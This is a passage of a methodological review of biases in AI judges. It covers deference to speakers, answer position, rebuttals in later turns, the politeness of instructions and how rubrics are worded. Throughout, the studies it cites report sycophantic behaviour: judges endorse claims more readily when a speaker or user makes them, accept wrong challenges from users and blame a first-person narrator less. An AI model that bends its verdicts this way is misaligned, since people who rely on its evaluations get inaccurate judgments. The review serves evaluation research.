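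The two verdicts contradict each other, so a consistent judge would endorse exactly one of them. When the verdicts were presented as statements, GPT-4o endorsed 39.3% of the correct ones and 29.6% of the incorrect ones. These rates add up to only 69%, so it must have rejected both verdicts in at least 31% of the arguments. When Speaker 2 gave the verdict, the rates added up to 127%, so GPT-4o must have endorsed both in at least 27% of the arguments. The statement framing is not a neutral baseline here, and a DDS of zero would only have meant that the judge was equally inconsistent in both framings.

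In a reversed test, where Speaker 1 gave the verdict on the poster, all four judges became *less* likely to endorse it, with scores from −57 to −69. Rabbani and colleagues take this as evidence that framing shifts judgments in a direction that depends on whose side the story favors. A simpler reading is that, after a long argument, the judges treated "Is Speaker 2 correct?" as a question about who was in the right, and sided with the poster both times. In one published explanation that fits this reading, the judge called Speaker 2 correct "in feeling upset" and said little about whether Speaker 1 had overreacted.

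### Human and AI speakers

Rabbani and colleagues tested whether the speaker's identity matters to GPT-4o mini by changing only the labels in the TruthfulQA conversations. The model's DDS was 28.0 with the plain labels Speaker 1 and Speaker 2.

| Label of the person or system answering | Change in DDS | Resulting DDS |
|---|---|---|
| User | +1.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | −5.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama | −11.5 | 16.5 |
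| LLM | −16.2 | 11.8 |

Names that suggested a gender or an ethnicity, and other neutral labels, changed the score by between −5.2 and +2.4. The largest gap was 17.7 points, between "User" and "LLM", which corresponds to a difference of about 9 points in the endorsement rate. The score stayed above zero, so the judge was still more lenient toward an LLM than toward a bare statement.

Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI. But the judge may instead expect an LLM's answers to be wrong more often. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary how reliable each speaker has been as well as whether the speaker is human. Rabbani and colleagues also used only one judge and one dataset.

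The 28.0 baseline may itself be sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In the study's main results, the same judge had a DDS of 16.8 on the same questions. The 28.0 almost exactly matches the earlier study's result for GPT-4o mini, and the two sets of endorsement rates differ mainly in the statement condition, where the later prompt placed the statement in a separate block. That layout change may explain most of the 11-point gap, which is about the size of the Llama effect. Because both studies used only one prompt for each framing, neither can separate the speaker effect from the effect of a particular prompt's wording or layout.

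### Attempts to reduce deference

Rabbani and colleagues also tried four remedies on Qwen 2.5 7B. One prompt told it to think independently, value honesty and ignore opinions in the conversation. Another said that all the speakers were AI agents and that no humans were involved. The other two remedies were forms of further training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the right verdicts on thousands of similar conversations, and direct preference optimization taught it to prefer the right verdict to the wrong one. These are the averages over the nine benchmark datasets:

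| Remedy | Accuracy, speaker | DDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 29.9 |
| Honesty prompt | 60.0% | 4.4 |
| "AI agents" prompt | 59.0% | 19.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.2% | 9.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 77.4% | 23.8 |

(The paper's summary table gives the honesty prompt a DDS of 10.4, but its nine separate scores average 4.4.)

The honesty prompt seems to have made the judge harsher without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. By my calculation, endorsement fell by 0.57 logits for true claims and 0.51 for false ones. A shift of that size is sensible where the judge was too lenient by about that much, but the original DDS ranged from 6.7 for medical questions to 40.0 for stereotypes. With the prompt, the score fell to −10.4 on medical questions and from 25.3 to −18.7 on math. Rabbani and colleagues call this over-correction. One would expect it if the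 prompt made the judge harsher by the same amount in every domain, because the original leniency varied.

The fine-tuning scores are harder to interpret because the researchers compared the trained judge's verdicts on speakers with the untrained judge's verdicts on statements. After supervised fine-tuning, the judge was right about every BBQ speaker and still had a DDS of 22.3. On HaluEval it was 98% accurate, yet its score of −19.3 counted as over-correction. A fair test would give the trained judge both framings.

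The failure was more serious on the Reddit data, where both fine-tuned judges endorsed about nine in ten verdicts, whether correct or incorrect. In most arguments, they therefore agreed with two contradictory claims. Their training on short factual exchanges did not transfer to long personal ones.

### Making one speaker the narrator

A judge may also be given a dispute from the perspective of someone involved in it, as with a customer complaint. Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested this in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* by replacing one username in a conversation with "Me" and leaving the messages unchanged.

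The conversations were arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. Human annotators had already labeled the attack, so the attacker's identity was known. Four judges answered three questions about each conversation:

| Question | Original usernames | Attacker is "Me" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a personal attack? (answered yes) | 75.8% | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Who made it? (named the attacker) | 78.5% | 72.0% | −6.5 |
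| Whose behavior was more problematic? (named the attacker) | 66.7% | 58.5% | −8.2 |

The label mattered more when the question involved more blame. When the researchers removed the final message, which contained the attack, the drop on the last question grew to 9.9 points, so the judges seem to rely more on the framing when they have less evidence. Changing a username to "Me" doesn't alter anyone's behavior, so the answer should stay the same, even though there is no gold label for whose behavior was worse and the attacker may have been provoked.

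The averages again hide large differences between judges. On the blame question with the attack visible, the drop was 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini.

Farzi and colleagues also report that 27% of the verdicts that originally blamed the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me". With the attack hidden, 41% changed. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since 17% of the "yes" verdicts on the first question with the attack hidden changed even though the overall rate hardly moved.

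When the narrator was someone other than the attacker, the judges named the attacker 13 points more often with two speakers, but the gain disappeared with six. This is better explained by elimination than by better judgment, because a judge that avoids blaming "Me" will name the attacker when only one other person is available.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Models aligned with the narrator's account in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be chance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) checks whether two replies assign fault for the act in the same way, and ignores differences in sympathy or tone. This precaution is useful in such comparisons because a kinder opening for a first-person narrator could otherwise be mistaken for a changed verdict.

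### Has the question changed?

One can object that "Is this statement correct?" and "Is this speaker correct?" are different questions, so a consistent judge may answer them differently. One of Rabbani and colleagues' examples asks what archaeologists spend most of their time doing and gives the answer "Digging". GPT-4o mini rejected this as a statement because archaeologists also do research and analysis, but accepted it from a speaker because digging is a primary activity. "Digging" is fairly reasonable as a casual reply, but it has to meet a higher standard to count as "the correct answer". The speaker version drops that phrase, so the two versions differ in more than the presence of a speaker.

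Attribution can also be legitimate evidence. People usually try to give true answers, so a judge might reasonably assign a claim higher initial odds of being right when it is attributed to someone. Under Bayes' rule, this increase adds the same number of logits to every claim, which is the pattern in the tables above. A shift of 0.7 logits amounts to doubling the initial odds. However, the label "Speaker 2" gives almost no information about who is talking, and half of the speakers' answers in the study were wrong. It is hard to see why such a label should double the odds, or cut them by two-thirds, as it does for GPT-4o in graduate science.

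Other examples look like plain mistakes. GPT-4o mini rejected the claim that there are bunkers under Denver Airport for lack of evidence, then called it plausible when a speaker made it because it matched "various theories". In about 31% of the roughly 2,400 changed verdicts, the main problem was that the judge acknowledged the same flaw in both framings but reached opposite conclusions. (GPT-4o mini did this classification, and it was also one of the judges under study, so the percentage is only a rough guide.)

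I think the objection holds for only some of the *DialDefer* results, especially those from Reddit. In the label experiment, the question was always whether the speaker was correct, and there was still a 17.7-point gap between speakers labeled as a user and as an LLM. The "Me" study also kept its questions the same. These two comparisons are better evidence of framing sensitivity than the main comparison, although a label like "LLM" may carry some information about reliability.

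A cleaner version of the main test would show the same question and answer twice, once under the labels "Question" and "Answer" and once under two speakers' names. Both prompts would ask whether the answer is factually correct. People should judge both versions too, because if their verdicts shift as much as the AI judge's, the framing has probably changed the task. A company using an AI judge should ask for exactly what it wants to know. "Is Speaker 2's last claim factually accurate?" leaves much less room for interpretation than "Is Speaker 2 correct?"

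### Evidence from newer models

The judges in *DialDefer*, *From Fact to Judgment* and the "Me" study are all old by now, and most were small even when new, so their scores should not be used as estimates for current judges. No published study seems to have repeated the statement-and-speaker comparison on the strongest models of late 2026, but there are results on related tasks.

*Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim depends on the stance implied by the user's prompt. Among the flagship models available in June, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. So a model can avoid deferring to users, but not all newer models do. When the prompts were instructions rather than conversation, every model became much more likely to go along with claims it would otherwise dispute.

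Attributing a claim to someone can also make it *less* persuasive. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how far new information moved models' probability estimates when it was presented either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the "someone said" version moved the estimates 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but Jhang has no human benchmark for how large it should be.

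*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test with false claims. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 30.8% of them when they were bare statements, 12.3% when they were framed as a belief and 17.5% when they came from an authority. Gemma and Qwen showed the opposite pattern in *DialDefer*, so a team can't assume even the direction of the speaker effect for a new judge.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a design that would help explain such differences. It attributes the same wrong answer to either the user or another source, and also has the two back different wrong answers. It tests GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. If other sources sway a model as much as the user does, at least part of its apparent deference to the user is a general response to new information in the prompt.

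## Answer position and the sequence of turns

A judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first. In a conversation, a claim can also arrive late, as a reply to an answer that somebody has already given. Position is an answer's place in a side-by-side comparison, and sequence is whether a claim comes in a later turn or beside its rival. A judge might favor whatever it reads first and still give way to every objection, so researchers need to test position and sequence separately. (The order of the questions in a rubric, which shifted some judges' severity in the hate-speech study, is a different matter again.)

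### A model of position

In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for paired comparisons, the log odds that one answer beats another equal the difference in their quality. Position adds one term:

- When A is first: log odds that A wins = quality difference + position effect
- When A is second: log odds that A wins = quality difference − position effect

The effect of answer position is positive when it favors the first answer and negative when it favors the second. The idea of a position effect is much older than AI judges, and *DIAL* (2026) credits Davidson and Beaver (1977) with an early version.

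Suppose a judge compares the same two answers, A and B, many times. A wins 80% of the time when it is first and 55% when it is second, or log odds of 1.386 and 0.201.

quality difference = (1.386 + 0.201) / 2 = 0.79

position effect = (1.386 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.59

Without the position effect, A would win 69% of the time. If the two answers were equally good, whichever came first would win 64% of the time.

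If A always came first, its estimated lead would be 1.39 logits instead of 0.79. Real data can be unbalanced in this way. In the MT-Bench comparisons, Claude v1 appeared second far more often than first, and Llama 13B appeared first far more often than second. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model with a position term to these comparisons and found an average position effect of −0.165, slightly in favor of the second answer. The paper treats this as confirmation of a bias, but the published 95% interval runs from −0.253 to 0.076 and so includes zero. The effect also varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337, so the average is a poor guide to any one judge.

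### What averaging both orders removes

Averaging the log odds from the two orders cancels the position effect exactly. People usually average the win rates instead, which here gives 67.5%, slightly closer to 50% than the correct 69%.

The larger the position effect, the more a model that omits it underestimates a judge's sensitivity to quality. In an example from *OSCAR* (2026), omitting a position effect of 4 logits lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.08. If two answers differ in quality by 1 logit, the better one wins 99.3% of the time when it is first and 4.7% when it is second. These average to 52%, or 0.08 logits, so a judge that can tell the answers apart appears to be guessing. When the model included position and other biases, the three lowest-rated judges changed on three of *OSCAR*'s four datasets.

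Averaging the two orders doesn't remove effects that are the same in both. If the judge prefers long answers, a long answer benefits in both orders, and the model's estimate of its quality includes that benefit. Random variation also remains. If a team runs each pair only once, in a random order, position effects cancel over many pairs but can still decide any single verdict.

Some evaluations run both orders and keep a winner only if the verdicts agree. According to *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), this rule, which MT-Bench uses, filters out the instability without resolving it. In the example above, one independent call in each order gives these results:

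| Result of the two calls | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins both | 44% |
| B wins both | 9% |
| The first answer wins both | 36% |
| The second answer wins both | 11% |

The rule discards 47% of the comparisons. A wins 83% of the rest, which exaggerates its true advantage.

However, position causes only a small part of that 47%. If a judge picked A 69% of the time in either order, it would have no position effect, but its verdicts would still differ in 43% of such pairs of calls. Swap tests therefore need repeated identical calls as a baseline, as other framing tests do.

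### Evidence from swapped answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, present SAGE, a test of judges' consistency that needs no human labels. They swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted every verdict that did not reverse as it should. The failure rate was 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These models are small or inexpensive, and the failures include chance variation and cases where the judge declared a tie in only one order, so the figures are best read as upper limits on the influence of position.

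*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, a study of models that compare edited images, includes the missing baseline, which is how often a judge reverses its verdict on an identical query. Qwen 3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the query and 60.9% when they changed the display order, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 29 comparisons 50 times each on two OpenAI models. The first answer won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions with GPT-4o mini, which is statistically significant, and on 17 with GPT-4.1 mini, which is not. However, the first answer, labeled A, always came from GPT-4o mini and the second from GPT-4o. Yagubyan acknowledges that the GPT-4o mini judge may therefore have preferred its own model's answers rather than the first position.

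According to the paper, the answer order was random on every trial, so a judge that consistently preferred one answer would pick the first position about half the time. Yet on eight questions, GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials. This suggests that the letter A stayed with one response regardless of its position, in which case the 21 wins are not evidence of a position effect.

The direction of the effect can also depend on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate position effect for each judge on comparisons of news summaries. The estimates are all negative, which means the judges favored the second answer, at −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 comparisons classed as position-biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge chose whichever answer came second in both orders in 794, and whichever came first in both orders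 in only one.

The same model looks almost unbiased in the study by Norman and colleagues, who measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when every MT-Bench pair appeared in both orders. (In the invented example, this distance would be 12.5 points.)

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
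| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, so a team can't assume the more capable model is safer. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results.

A judge can also have a low figure in this table because opposite biases on different questions cancel out. The share of verdicts that change with the order would show such biases. Norman and colleagues report this share for 16 judges, with a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. The share rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o mini, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

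Other recent results cover a wide range:

- Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the rate fell from 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B to between 11.7% and 14.7% for four MiniMax models.
- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, eight judges averaged 31.4% and the best had 24.4%.
- In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

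These rates are not directly comparable, because they depend on how close the answers are in quality. With a position effect of 0.59 logits, an answer that is 3 logits better wins 97% of the time when first and 92% when second. If the two answers are equally good, the first wins 64% of the time and the second 36%. Feng and colleagues found about 200% more inconsistency when all the answers to a question came from one model than when they came from six models of varying ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

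*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that account for most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. This is a fair point when ranking chatbots of very different quality, but it is less reassuring in training, where a judge often chooses between similar answers from one model.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of their position effects is unknown.

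### Pairs with no real difference

Showing the judge the same answer twice removes differences in quality. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* calls a preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in the dark. In a controlled test, three fairly old open models called a tie on all 40 duplicates of ordinary text.

They did much worse on 60 pairs of answers that had different wording but met the same requirements on a checklist:

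| Judge | Same answer wins in both orders | Same position wins in both orders | Tie in one order only | Tie in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama passed the test with duplicate answers perfectly but chose by position in 58 of the 60 other pairs. Duplicates are therefore a poor test for position bias, presumably because identical text is easy to recognize. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders may have found a real difference that the checklist omits, but quality can't explain picking the same position both times.

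Llama could still detect differences in quality. It chose the better answer in 61% of calls when that answer met one more requirement than the other, and in every call when the gap was five requirements. This fits the position model, in which a large enough difference in quality outweighs any fixed position effect.

Stricter instructions can remove false preferences, but they can also make a judge miss real differences. With a strict prompt, Qwen 2.5 32B called every equal pair a tie. But it also called many pairs ties when one answer met one more requirement than the other, so its success rate on those pairs fell from 94% to 50%.

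The effect of answer order can also depend on the instructions. On 102 new pairs from a public benchmark, Qwen 2.5 32B chose the better answer 87% of the time in one order and 78% in the other under neutral instructions. Under strict instructions, the rates were 46% and 72%. A second judge showed no clear interaction, and the researchers could not rule out changes in the model service during the test. Still, a position effect measured with one prompt may not apply to another. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a design suited to checking this, crossing both answer orders with three rubric wordings for each of five judges. It estimates the log odds from a single call, using the probabilities that the model assigns to verdicts A and B.

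Position effects do not always occur. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* also tested Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super on 96 pairs of short programs that differed in their code but gave the same results. All three called every pair a tie in both orders. However, the programs were simple enough for the judges to work out whether they were equivalent, which is rarely possible with two essays.

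### A rebuttal in a later turn

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model. The original answer was correct in about half of the pairs. To test the effect of sequence, they presented the conflicting answer, with its full reasoning, either as a rebuttal from the user in the next turn or beside the original answer in a new prompt.

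The table shows how often each model chose the conflicting answer. The shifts in logits are my own calculation.

| Model | Wrong challenge accepted, side by side → later turn | Right challenge accepted, side by side → later turn | Shift, wrong | Shift, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% → 80.3% | 69.7% → 91.6% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5% → 66.7% | 71.3% → 89.1% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
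| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7% → 49.6% | 55.6% → 80.6% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% → 23.5% | 39.7% → 49.0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1% → 66.5% | 73.6% → 80.3% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3% → 20.8% | 39.7% → 48.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.3% → 27.5% | 41.1% → 45.6% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% → 26.8% | 54.5% → 46.6% | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Seven of the eight models accepted more challenges when they came in a later turn, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 was not statistically significant. Within each model, the shifts for right and wrong challenges were similar. As with speaker attribution, the framing mostly changes the model's leniency.

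Several things besides the order of turns differ between the two versions, so these results don't isolate the effect of order. In the later-turn version, the first answer is the model's own and the challenge comes from a user, while in the side-by-side version, neither answer has a named author. The rebuttal instructions are to assess the new reasoning and reply with only a letter. The side-by-side instructions are to analyze both answers before deciding, which could make the model more careful.

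Answer position could also affect the results, since Kim and Khashabi don't report swapping the two answers in the side-by-side prompt. If the challenge always came second, a preference for second answers would raise its acceptance rate in that prompt. GPT-4o mini showed such a preference in *BayesJudge*, which might explain why it is the exception in the table, but nobody has tested this explanation.

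The wording of the later turn matters even more than the layout. On average, models accepted the challenge 44% of the time when it was presented side by side and 56% when it came as a rebuttal with full reasoning. Acceptance was 24% when the rebuttal contained only the answer letter, and 85% when the user wrote a short sentence asserting what the answer should be.

### Reordered debates

A few studies change who speaks first in a debate between AI agents. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model had more influence on the group's final answer when it spoke before two weaker ones than after them. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early in the debates, all the agents leaned toward the party of whichever partisan spoke first, but this effect had mostly disappeared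 by the closing remarks. Both studies measure the debaters' own views. Because debaters react to what they have just read, changing the order also changes the arguments.

Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, come closer to testing judges. GPT-4o agents debated whether news stories were real, and other GPT-4o agents scored the debate. Reversing which side spoke first changed the verdict on 7 of 100 fake stories and 5 of 100 real ones. Han and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to speaking order. But they appear to have regenerated the debates, with random variation in the wording, and they don't report how often a rerun in the original order would change the verdict. Giving the two sides more neutral names changed the verdict on 5 fake stories and 4 real ones, so a rate of around 5% may be mostly chance.

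None of these studies measures how turn order alone affects a judge that took no part in the dialogue. A direct test would give the judge two versions of a finished dialogue, with the same words but the turns in a different order.

### Isolating the order of turns

A suitable experiment could use 200 questions, each with two fixed answers. The answers must make sense on their own, because a reply such as "I disagree with that" can't come first. The judge always has to say which answer is factually correct, with the same instructions about reasoning and the same output format. Only the layout and the order vary:

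| Layout | What it adds to the previous layout |
|---|---|
| Two answers in a list, headed Speaker 1 and Speaker 2 | – |
| The same answers as turns in a transcript | Turn-taking |
| The same turns in a live conversation, with the judge giving the first answer and the user the second | The judge's own commitment and the user's role |

Each answer comes first half the time in every layout. This is possible even in the live conversation, because a researcher can insert either answer as the judge's earlier turn, whichever model wrote it. With two calls per combination, the experiment requires 2,400 calls per judge.

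Suppose answer A wins 70% of the time when it is first in a list and 60% when it is second. When the same answers are presented as turns in a transcript, A wins 60% of the time when it is first and 70% when it is second. The quality difference is 0.63 logits in both layouts, but the position effect changes from 0.22 to −0.22. The transcript format therefore shifted the judge's preference 0.44 logits toward the later speaker. If A had always come first, the researcher would have seen only A's win rate fall from 70% to 60%, which could also mean that the transcript made A look worse wherever it appeared.

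The live conversation still changes two things at once. To separate them, a researcher could add a version of the transcript that labels the first speaker as the judge itself and leaves the second unnamed.

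## Tone and wording of the judge's instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its scores even when the speaker and the order of the answers stay the same. The rewording may change only the tone of the request, for example by making it ruder, or it may change the rubric itself. The tone of the text being judged is a separate problem.

### Five levels of politeness

The most direct evidence on the tone of instructions comes from Zhang and Li. Eight judges rated the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. Human assessors had already rated all 3,498 query-passage pairs. Five cheaper judges rated every pair twice, and three flagship models rated a fixed 40% of them. Zhang and Li kept the rubric the same but worded the request around it at five levels of politeness, from rude to deferential, with three paraphrases at each level. A politeness classifier confirmed that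 the levels were in the intended order.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the human ratings under the neutral requests, and how much the two extremes changed it. The measure is a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses.

| Judge | Agreement, neutral | Change, rude | Change, deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
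| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

Only DeepSeek responded systematically to tone. It became stricter when requests were either rude or deferential, and its agreement with the humans rose by about 0.05 in both cases. A study that compared only these two extremes would have found a difference of 0.001 and concluded that tone doesn't affect this judge. An analysis should therefore treat the levels of politeness as separate categories rather than assume that scores rise or fall steadily with it.

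Gemini 3.1 Pro may also be sensitive to tone. Its results varied 2.35 times as much between tone levels as between paraphrases at the same level, compared with 1.58 times for DeepSeek. It used 120% more reasoning tokens on rude requests than on neutral ones, but its agreement was lowest on the rude requests.

The rude requests also discouraged explanations, so DeepSeek may have become stricter under them partly because it explained less. Explaining less can't account for its similar response to the deferential requests.

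### Tone as a shift in severity

Zhang and Li argue that tone mainly changes a judge's severity. Under neutral requests, DeepSeek's average score was 0.543 points above the human average. Becoming stricter brought its scores closer to the humans' scores, so its agreement with humans could rise even if it was no better at recognizing relevant passages.

The prediction depends on the gap between the judge's average and the human average, and on how far a tone shifts the judge:

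change in distance = |gap + shift| − |gap|

A negative result means that the judge has moved toward the human standard, so agreement should rise. Suppose a rude request lowers three judges' average scores by 0.2 points:

| Gap under neutral requests | Gap under rude requests | Change in distance | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Rises |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | About the same |
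| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | Falls |

To test this, Zhang and Li compared the change in distance with the change in agreement for seven judges, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the four non-neutral levels. The rank correlation was −0.799. Both quantities came from the same scores, so a few unusual queries could have affected both and exaggerated the link. Zhang and Li therefore split the queries in half, calculated the distance on one half and the agreement on the other, then swapped the halves. The correlation was still −0.683 (p = 0.019).

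The split removes shared noise, but the two measures are also related by definition. Weighted kappa penalizes every point of difference from the human score, so it tends to fall when a judge's average moves away from the human average. The correlation shows that shifts in severity accompany much of the change in agreement, but the judges' ability to tell passages apart may also have changed. All seven judges started out more lenient than the humans, so the prediction remains untested for judges that start out too strict.

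The rankings provide a better check because a uniform shift in severity would not change them. Across all 32 comparisons with the neutral requests, the largest average change in NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the top ten results are ordered, was 0.011. If tone had made DeepSeek much better at telling good results from poor ones, its rankings should have improved too.

Tone still reordered some passages. The rank correlation with the neutral ordering (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.743 to 0.947. Without ties, 0.743 would mean that about 13% of the pairs of passages had swapped order. Zhang and Li give no equivalent figure for two runs of the same prompt, so some of the reordering may be due to chance.

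They also suggest that the severity account can reconcile earlier conflicting findings on whether rudeness helps. I doubt that it explains results from multiple-choice tests, where the model just picks an answer and has no severity to shift. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) found that threats cut GPT-5 nano's accuracy from 82% to 71% but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found small effects that mostly lost statistical significance when the researchers pooled subjects, and neither paper's result is much evidence about judging.

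### Paraphrases nested in tone

For a single judge, the model with paraphrases nested in tone is:

score = mean + response + tone + paraphrase + response-by-tone + response-by-paraphrase + residual

Tone is a fixed factor whose effects sum to zero, and paraphrase is a random factor. The paraphrase term is how far a wording moves the average score from the average for its tone. The two interaction terms cover changes in the scores of individual responses. With several judges, the model also needs a judge-by-tone term, because tone affected DeepSeek's scores so differently from those of the other judges.

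With thousands of responses, nearly all the uncertainty about a tone effect comes from the paraphrases:

standard error of the difference between two tones ≈ √(2 × paraphrase variance / paraphrases per tone)

Suppose wordings of the same tone typically differ from their average by 0.10 points. The standard error of the difference between two tones is then 0.14 with one paraphrase per tone, 0.08 with three and 0.04 with twelve. If blunt requests scored 0.12 points lower than neutral ones, three paraphrases per tone would be too few to establish an effect of bluntness, and adding more passages would not reduce this standard error.

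An analyst who ignored the nesting might treat the 10,494 scores for each tone (3,498 passages under three paraphrases) as independent. If scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between two tones would appear to be 0.014, and the same 0.12-point difference would appear to be more than eight standard errors from zero.

In real data from Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of three deferential paraphrases cut agreement with the humans from 0.45 to 0.27, while the other two had no such effect. A study that used only that paraphrase would have reported that extreme politeness greatly reduces the judge's agreement with humans. The average of all three is also misleading. If the other two paraphrases were both at about 0.45, the average was 0.39, and the one paraphrase explains the drop of about 0.05 in the table. By my calculation, the standard error from wording alone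 is about 0.06, so there is no good evidence that politeness has an effect.

The politeness classifier could not have identified the problem, because it gave all three sentences the same score. It did help explain an unusual DeepSeek result. One mildly rude paraphrase made DeepSeek stricter than the other two did, and the classifier had rated that paraphrase less polite (0.53, against 0.73 to 0.77 for the others). The paraphrase may therefore have differed in tone as well as wording.

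A many-facet Rasch model can use the same structure by subtracting a tone effect and a paraphrase effect from the log odds of a higher score. The paraphrase effects have to average zero within each tone to set the zero point.

### The language and structure of a rubric

Rewording the rubric is riskier than rewording the request around it, because the judge has to apply the rubric's exact words. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested this on support conversations between a counselor and a client. They wrote each of 12 criteria in four structures, in both Korean and English. Six inexpensive models from three providers judged each criterion "met", "violated" or "not applicable" in 60 real conversations, translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed ones.

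The examples below are shortened. The last two columns show chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between judges from different providers on the constructed Korean conversations.

| Structure | Example | Korean rubric | English rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counselor gives a summary in the final turn. | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | The counselor does not finish the final turn without a summary. | 0.51 | 0.78 |
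| Conditional | If the client has not declined a summary, the counselor gives one in the final turn. | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | The counselor gives a summary in the final turn, unless the client has declined one. | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Across all the conversations, agreement was 0.687 with Korean rubrics and 0.745 with English ones. The average odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high for the three more complicated structures as for the affirmative one. Adding an example of a conversation that satisfied the rubric and one that violated it did not close the gap between the languages. Judges from the same provider did not agree significantly more than judges from different providers.

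The affirmative and negated versions are meant to be equivalent, as are the conditional and exception versions, so a consistent judge should give both versions in a pair the same verdict. The judges gave the two versions different verdicts in 11% to 15% of cases, depending on the pair and the language. On the constructed conversations with Korean rubrics, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent when Han and Kim repeated identical calls, so part of its rate is due to chance.

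Some verdicts changed because the judge applied the rule in reverse. In one conversation, the counselor summarized at the end, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted this but returned "violated" under the Korean negated rule. In 23 of 25 cases where a model changed its verdict on this criterion only in Korean, the negated Korean version gave the opposite of the other three verdicts.

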